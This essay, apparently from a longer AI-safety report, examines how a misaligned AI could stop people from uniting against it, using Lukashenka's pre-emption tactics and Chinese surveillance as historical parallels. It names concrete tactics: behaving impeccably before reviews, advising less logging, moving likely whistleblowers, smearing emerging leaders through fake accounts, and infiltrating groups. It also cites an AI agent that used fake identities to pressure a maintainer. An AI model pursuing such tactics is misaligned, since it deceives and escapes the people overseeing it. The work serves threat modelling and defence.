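These experiments used headlines and policy arguments, and nobody in them had to turn down a valuable offer. A government might recognise that an offer is meant to split the coalition and still accept it, as A does in the example despite fully understanding its position. Negotiators would benefit more from rehearsing specific offers together and agreeing on a reply to each. Specific public warnings can also help. In early 2022 the United States published intelligence about pretexts Russia might invent for invading Ukraine. Russia invaded anyway, but the warnings made it harder for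 such pretexts to divide Ukraine's supporters.

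## Which of these conditions could a capable AI remove in advance?

Warnings and rehearsed replies only help a coalition that already exists, and a ruler who acts early enough may keep one from forming. Some autocrats have practised pre-emption for decades, removing conditions for successful opposition before the opposition can use them.

### What Lukashenka did before he was in danger

Alyaksandr Lukashenka won the presidency of Belarus in 1994 as an outsider, in a fairly clean election. *Preempting Democracy* (Silitski, 2005) describes how he spent the next ten years making sure that nobody could beat him the same way. He attacked opponents while they were still weak, targeted newspapers with few readers, and broke the rules in votes he would probably have won anyway.

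Several possible challengers for the 2001 election died or disappeared in 1999. One of them, Viktar Hanchar, was becoming important in the opposition but was far from its undisputed leader. The prosecutor's investigation cast suspicion on a special police unit. Lukashenka had the unit's alleged commander released, and he dismissed the officials who had pressed charges.

After Milošević fell in October 2000, Lukashenka prepared for a Serbian-style challenge to the count. The authorities banned exit polls and, a few days before the 2001 vote, refused accreditation to more than 2,000 observers. Officials usually counted the ballots with their backs to the observers who remained. The regime shut down the mobile phone network from when polls closed until Lukashenka declared victory.

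Meanwhile, the opposition had united behind Uladzimir Hancharyk, a centrist trade union leader who was supposed to do in Belarus what Koštunica had done in Serbia. Officials gave him 15% of the vote and Lukashenka 75%. Independent polls later suggested that a fair count would have given Hancharyk about 32% and Lukashenka 56%, so the fraud was large but probably did not change the winner. Protests attracted a few thousand people and ended within two days.

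Lukashenka then made it harder for insiders to disobey him. In January 2004 state companies replaced permanent jobs with one-year contracts, which managers could decline to renew, so an employee who refused to help falsify a result could easily lose their income. That October he held a referendum on whether he could run for a third term. Officials reported 79% support, while a Gallup exit poll found no more than 49%. The poll did little to help the opposition because they couldn't tell people about it. Most Belarusians never heard the lower figure, and 48% of people in a later survey thought the vote had been free and fair.

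Silitski considers pre-emption the main reason that political change was unlikely in Belarus. But his evidence comes from one country, and Lukashenka also had real support, especially among rural and elderly voters. It is hard to say how Lukashenka would have done without pre-emption or without that support.

In 2020, Lukashenka's method failed to prevent a compromise leader from emerging. He jailed two of his strongest rivals and kept a third off the ballot, but he let Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya run because he did not take a woman seriously as an opponent. The three rivals' campaigns united behind her within days. She promised little more than to free political prisoners and hold new elections, so other opposition groups had no reason to fear her victory. Hundreds of thousands of people protested when officials gave her about 10% of the vote. Lukashenka survived with Russian support because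 he had kept the security forces from defecting.

### When arrests become cheaper than welfare

To stop a protest before it starts, a ruler has to know who might organise it. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) divides a regime's opponents into radicals, who are more likely to organise protests, and moderates, who may join them. Both groups hide their opinions. A ruler who can't tell them apart has to spend on welfare and public services to keep the moderates at home, but one with better information can arrest the radicals instead.

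For example, suppose a protest would cost the ruler 100. He can prevent it for certain by spending 50 on public services, or he can spend 10 on police, who will find the organisers in time with probability *d*. He should choose the police if

10 + 100(1 − d) < 50,

which means that *d* has to be above 60%. If new technology raised the police's chance of success from 50% to 70%, he would stop paying for the services and start making arrests.

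Xu tested this idea using the Golden Shield Project, a surveillance system that China's police introduced in stages across about 3,000 counties. The first stage connected population databases to identity checks in places such as hotels and railway stations. If someone on a blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing to present a petition, the system alerted the local police. Xu compared changes in counties that had completed the system by 2005 with changes in those that had not. The first group went on to spend 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts by one method of estimation and 3.6% more by another. Xu treats these estimates as upper and lower limits.

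The second stage added street cameras, starting in 660 pilot counties. Each pilot county detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than it otherwise would have, compared with an average of 0.13 for all counties. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly where the first stage was complete. Xu calculates that the shortfall in public spending was about 60% larger than the increase in security spending, so counties were not just moving money from one budget to the other.

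The authorities did not choose the counties at random, and the list of prisoners is incomplete. By 2017 the numbers of prisoners in pilot and other counties had also converged. Xu can't tell whether the police had already arrested most dissidents or the dissidents had learned to hide. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that surveillance also affects ordinary people's behaviour less as they get used to it. But they may not object to it much. An abstract of a talk by Xu in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022) suggests that digital surveillance can expand quickly because it is unintrusive.

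Opposition groups sometimes produce information that the ruler can use against them. CDDRL's *Resisting Electoral Authoritarianism* summarises Samet's warning that a stronger party organisation also produces lists of members and branches, which help a regime choose its targets. In Venezuela, millions of people signed petitions to remove Hugo Chávez, and in 2004 his government distributed a list of the signers throughout the bureaucracy. According to research that Xu cites, the signers' earnings then fell by 5%.

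A misaligned AI might have much better information than a police force, though it would have no police of its own. If it could identify the few people who could bring a coalition together, it could offer them good jobs elsewhere or have someone accuse them of misconduct. That could cost far less than bribing governments.

### Infiltrators and forged letters

Timing seems to matter in repression. Xu describes a study by Christopher Sullivan of police repression in Guatemala. The police could destroy a group if they knew enough to attack its organisers repeatedly during their secret preparations, but resistance grew when they attacked protests already under way.

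A government can also turn groups against each other by working from inside them, or by pretending to be inside. In January 1969 the FBI sent an anonymous letter to Jeff Fort, the leader of a Chicago gang called the Blackstone Rangers. In it, the FBI claimed that the Black Panthers, who had discussed an alliance with him, were planning to have him killed. The alliance never happened, but the letter may not have been the reason, because the two groups had already quarrelled.

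Before the First World War, the Russian police recruited Roman Malinovsky, a leading Bolshevik who won a seat in parliament in 1912, and had him help keep the Bolsheviks apart from their socialist rivals, the Mensheviks. Lenin wanted the same split for his own reasons. The parties stayed apart, and in 1917 the Bolsheviks, who proved more dangerous than the police had expected, seized power.

The police needed years to put one man in Malinovsky's position. An AI could join many groups at once under different names, or members might invite it in as an assistant to take minutes and draft letters.

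### What can AI systems do now?

The most thorough evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026). In four experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations with either an AI or a human, and rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. Most of the conversations were about British policies.

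| Who tried to persuade | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| AI systems | About 13 points |

The debaters had helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for a £1,000 prize. Most of them later returned for two four-hour sessions of practice with the AI that had beaten them, but it still did better by 4.1 points. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. At full speed it made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 when they slowed it down. Conversations with more claims were more persuasive whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants largely could not tell which claims were accurate.

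In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the humans' effect. If the decline was steady, the AI's effect halved every three or four months. At that rate, an AI that persuaded officials two years before an incident would have little remaining effect on them when it happened, unless it kept talking to them. That might not be hard, since hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week.

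An AI could also influence people by pretending to be a crowd. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of groups of AI agents that imitate human social behaviour. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) builds on their work and reserves the word "swarm" for agents that keep lasting identities, share information, adapt to people's responses and act with some independence, which excludes fake accounts that mostly follow human instructions. The components of such swarms are emerging, but nobody has proven that fully autonomous ones are in wide use.

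*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) says there is evidence that AI agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control. Reproducing those patterns doesn't mean the agents would change anyone's mind.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a case outside the laboratory in which an AI agent used fake identities during a test to pressure a software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

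### Splitting a coalition is a different task

None of this evidence shows whether an AI can split an organised group, and no published experiment seems to have tested it. Participants in the persuasion study were paid volunteers talking to a stranger. A government has advisers, records and long-standing relationships, and it would lose much more than a £1 bonus by making a mistake. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may respond differently to persuaders they already know and trust.

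An AI could break a coalition by winning over only some of its members. Suppose a coalition has ten governments, and the AI has a 5% chance of winning over each one, independently of the others. If the coalition needs all ten, the AI has a 40% chance of breaking it. If any eight are enough, the chance is only about 1%. With a 20% chance of winning over each government, these figures rise to 89% and 32%. The attempts would not really be independent, because one defection would make the remaining members doubt each other. Spare members would still help a great deal, but a coalition has none if each government controls something that would be enough for the AI to survive on.

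The AI might also change what people expect of each other without changing their opinion of the AI. In the contingent offer example, a group that thought the AI was 75% likely to keep its promise would refuse only if it was more than 61% sure that its partner would refuse too. Fake accounts posing as the partner's supporters could reduce that confidence from 70% to 55%, and the group would accept. When Weingast's ruler robs both groups, a one in six chance of support is enough for either to resist, so a manipulator would have to make them far more pessimistic to stop them from resisting.

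### Which conditions are most exposed?

An AI trying to prevent people from agreeing on a trigger for action would do best to start before governments signed a treaty. It could help officials draft vague wording, or suggest exceptions that each sounded reasonable. It would need negotiators who used it as an assistant, or a company that lobbied on its behalf. Few people would be suspicious, because companies often ask for vague rules. Once a treaty was in force, the AI would have to seek an amendment, which people would be more likely to notice.

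An AI could get around fixed review dates more easily. Xu cites research by Rory Truex showing that China's government anticipates events likely to bring protesters together and represses dissidents beforehand. An AI could likewise prepare for a review by behaving impeccably in the weeks before it, so inspectors would need to make unannounced visits too. The AI could also confuse people about past incidents, since noise alone can stop a threshold from working in Little and colleagues' election model.

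A shared count is easiest to prevent before the records exist, which is presumably why Lukashenka banned exit polls. A few weeks before it planned to misbehave, an AI that managed a company's computers might recommend keeping fewer logs to save money. It would need access to only that company's systems. Published hashes would reveal an altered log, but not one that nobody had kept. Chips and electricity would be harder to conceal, because factories, shipping companies and power suppliers keep their own records. The AI would have to corrupt several of these, and any inconsistency could give it away.

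Defection is probably the most vulnerable of the five conditions. An AI could make itself less dependent on people by encouraging companies to replace their staff. This could happen openly over several years, and most people would regard it as ordinary cost-cutting. In the meantime, an AI with access to staff messages could work out which employees were most likely to speak up. It might then suggest moving them to another project, much as Lukashenka fired his security chief for meeting protesters. The employees would have trouble proving why they had been moved.

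To prevent a compromise leader from emerging, an AI would have to find that person before they became well known. It could look for people whom several rival groups trusted, then use fake accounts to spread accusations about them. If the groups didn't know where the accusations came from and blamed each other, the campaign would do more damage than the accusations alone. But the AI would also have to guess who might become acceptable later. It might not underestimate Tsikhanouskaya for being a woman, as Lukashenka did, but few people in Belarus would have named her as a future leader six months before the 2020 election.

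Foresight is the hardest condition to remove completely, because people can't unlearn the history of such tactics all at once. An AI could get around this by making its offers before a coalition existed. It might give one country cheap medical research and another software for its army, so each had something to lose by the time anyone proposed joint action. This would take years and a lot of resources, but each deal would look like ordinary business. The AI could also wait for people to stop paying attention. Psychological inoculation against misinformation can wear off within months, and a few false alarms could make people ignore warnings sooner.

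| Condition | What it relied on | Does it carry over? | How an AI could pre-empt it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal election | A public date, one question and a rule that existed beforehand | Partly, through agreed thresholds and review dates | Keep the rule vague, confuse the evidence, behave well before reviews | Permission to operate that lapses unless governments renew it |
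| Shared count | Signed paper records and witnesses from rival parties | Well for chips and electricity, less well for an AI's behaviour | Prevent people from making records, or run the monitoring tools | Deliveries of chips, electricity meters, victims' own records |
| Defection | Soldiers, police and officials whom the ruler needed | Only while the AI needs people | Replace its human helpers, isolate likely whistleblowers | People who control electricity, buildings and legal permission |
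| Compromise leader | Someone whose victory rivals did not greatly fear | Partly, because the winners may keep powerful AI systems | Discredit or capture likely leaders early | Deputies, separate roles, people the AI overlooked |
| Foresight about splits | Experience of earlier offers, and pledges against separate deals | Yes, if people keep practising | Make deals before a coalition forms, wear people out with false alarms | Deposits, shared payments, rehearsed replies |

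### What would make pre-emption difficult?

Lukashenka controlled the police before his opponents were strong. An AI, by contrast, would probably have to begin while it was relatively weak and people were watching it closely. Developers also replace their models often. An AI that needed two years to prepare for a conflict would gain nothing if its developer retired it after one, unless its successor shared its goals. If governments made agreements early, they might have them in place before any AI could interfere.

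Pre-emption also takes many separate actions, and one mistake can expose the rest. Suppose each action independently has a 2% chance of being discovered. After 50 actions, the chance that at least one has been discovered is 64%. If a more careful AI cut the risk to 0.2% per action, that chance would fall to about 10%. So exposure is a serious problem for a clumsy manipulator but perhaps not for a very capable one.

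Exposure can do a manipulator a lot of harm. In March 1971 activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, stole its paper files and sent copies to newspapers. The files revealed the programme behind the letter to Jeff Fort, and the FBI formally ended it the following month. An autocrat can similarly lose votes when his repression is visible, at least where elections are fair enough for him to be defeated. People who learned that an AI had been inventing their quarrels would have good reason to reconsider them. They might also start to suspect that all their genuine quarrels were fake, which would make those harder to settle.

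A ruler can successfully pre-empt opposition and still face resistance. Belarusians protested after Lukashenka won again in 2006, but failed to remove him. Silitski argued in *Belarus* that activists could nevertheless make repression more damaging to the regime and prepare for later opportunities. People facing an AI could rely on the same approach only if the AI's power was not growing in the meantime.

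An AI that still depended on people could not remove all of these conditions at once. If it cut back a company's records too far, managers might be unable to run the business that paid for its computers. It could also lose the engineers who kept it working if it drove out everyone who might object. It would have to choose which conditions to attack first, and the remaining ones might be enough for people to unite against it.

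Some forms of cooperation are harder for an AI to interfere with. Belarus's opposition groups met in restaurants, private apartments, Western embassies and even forests after new rules prevented them from renting state property. People who meet in person can be fairly sure whom they are talking to, and they can keep handwritten minutes that nobody can alter remotely. An AI would need human helpers to forge thousands of such documents. But meetings like these are slow and small. The AI could also listen through a participant's phone, or a participant could report to it afterwards, as Malinovsky reported to the police.

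### Could another AI help people agree?

People could use AI themselves to translate, compare records, or look for networks of fake accounts. Such networks are hard to identify because real people often post similar things at the same time without coordinating. A coalition that relied too heavily on AI to find them might dismiss its own supporters as fakes.

AI might also help rivals find common ground. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published an experiment in *Science* with a system they called the Habermas Machine. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on political questions. The system drafted statements that it predicted the group would support, collected criticisms of the most popular one and revised it. The whole project had 5,734 participants. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human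 mediators about 56% of the time, and opinions within the groups tended to move closer together.

This is encouraging, but 56% is only a modest advantage, and the human mediators were not professionals. The participants also had nothing to lose by agreeing, whereas a negotiator who endorses a joint statement may have to give up weapons or close a data centre. Nobody in the experiment was trying to sabotage the discussion either.

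The system predicted how each member of the group would respond to different wordings. To find an issue that could divide a group, a manipulative AI would need the same ability. A mediator trying to split two governments could tell each that the other had rejected a compromise, or draft a clause that they would later interpret differently. The governments might not notice for months. If the mediator also knew the least that each side would accept, it could tell an adversary how much to offer.

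Rivals could reduce these risks by having two systems from different developers work on the same text, and by running them on computers that neither the developers nor the other side could access. They could exchange their written positions directly, so that each could check the mediator's summary against the original. They could also keep their final concessions out of the system, which would make it a less useful mediator but would leave much less for anyone trying to divide them to exploit.
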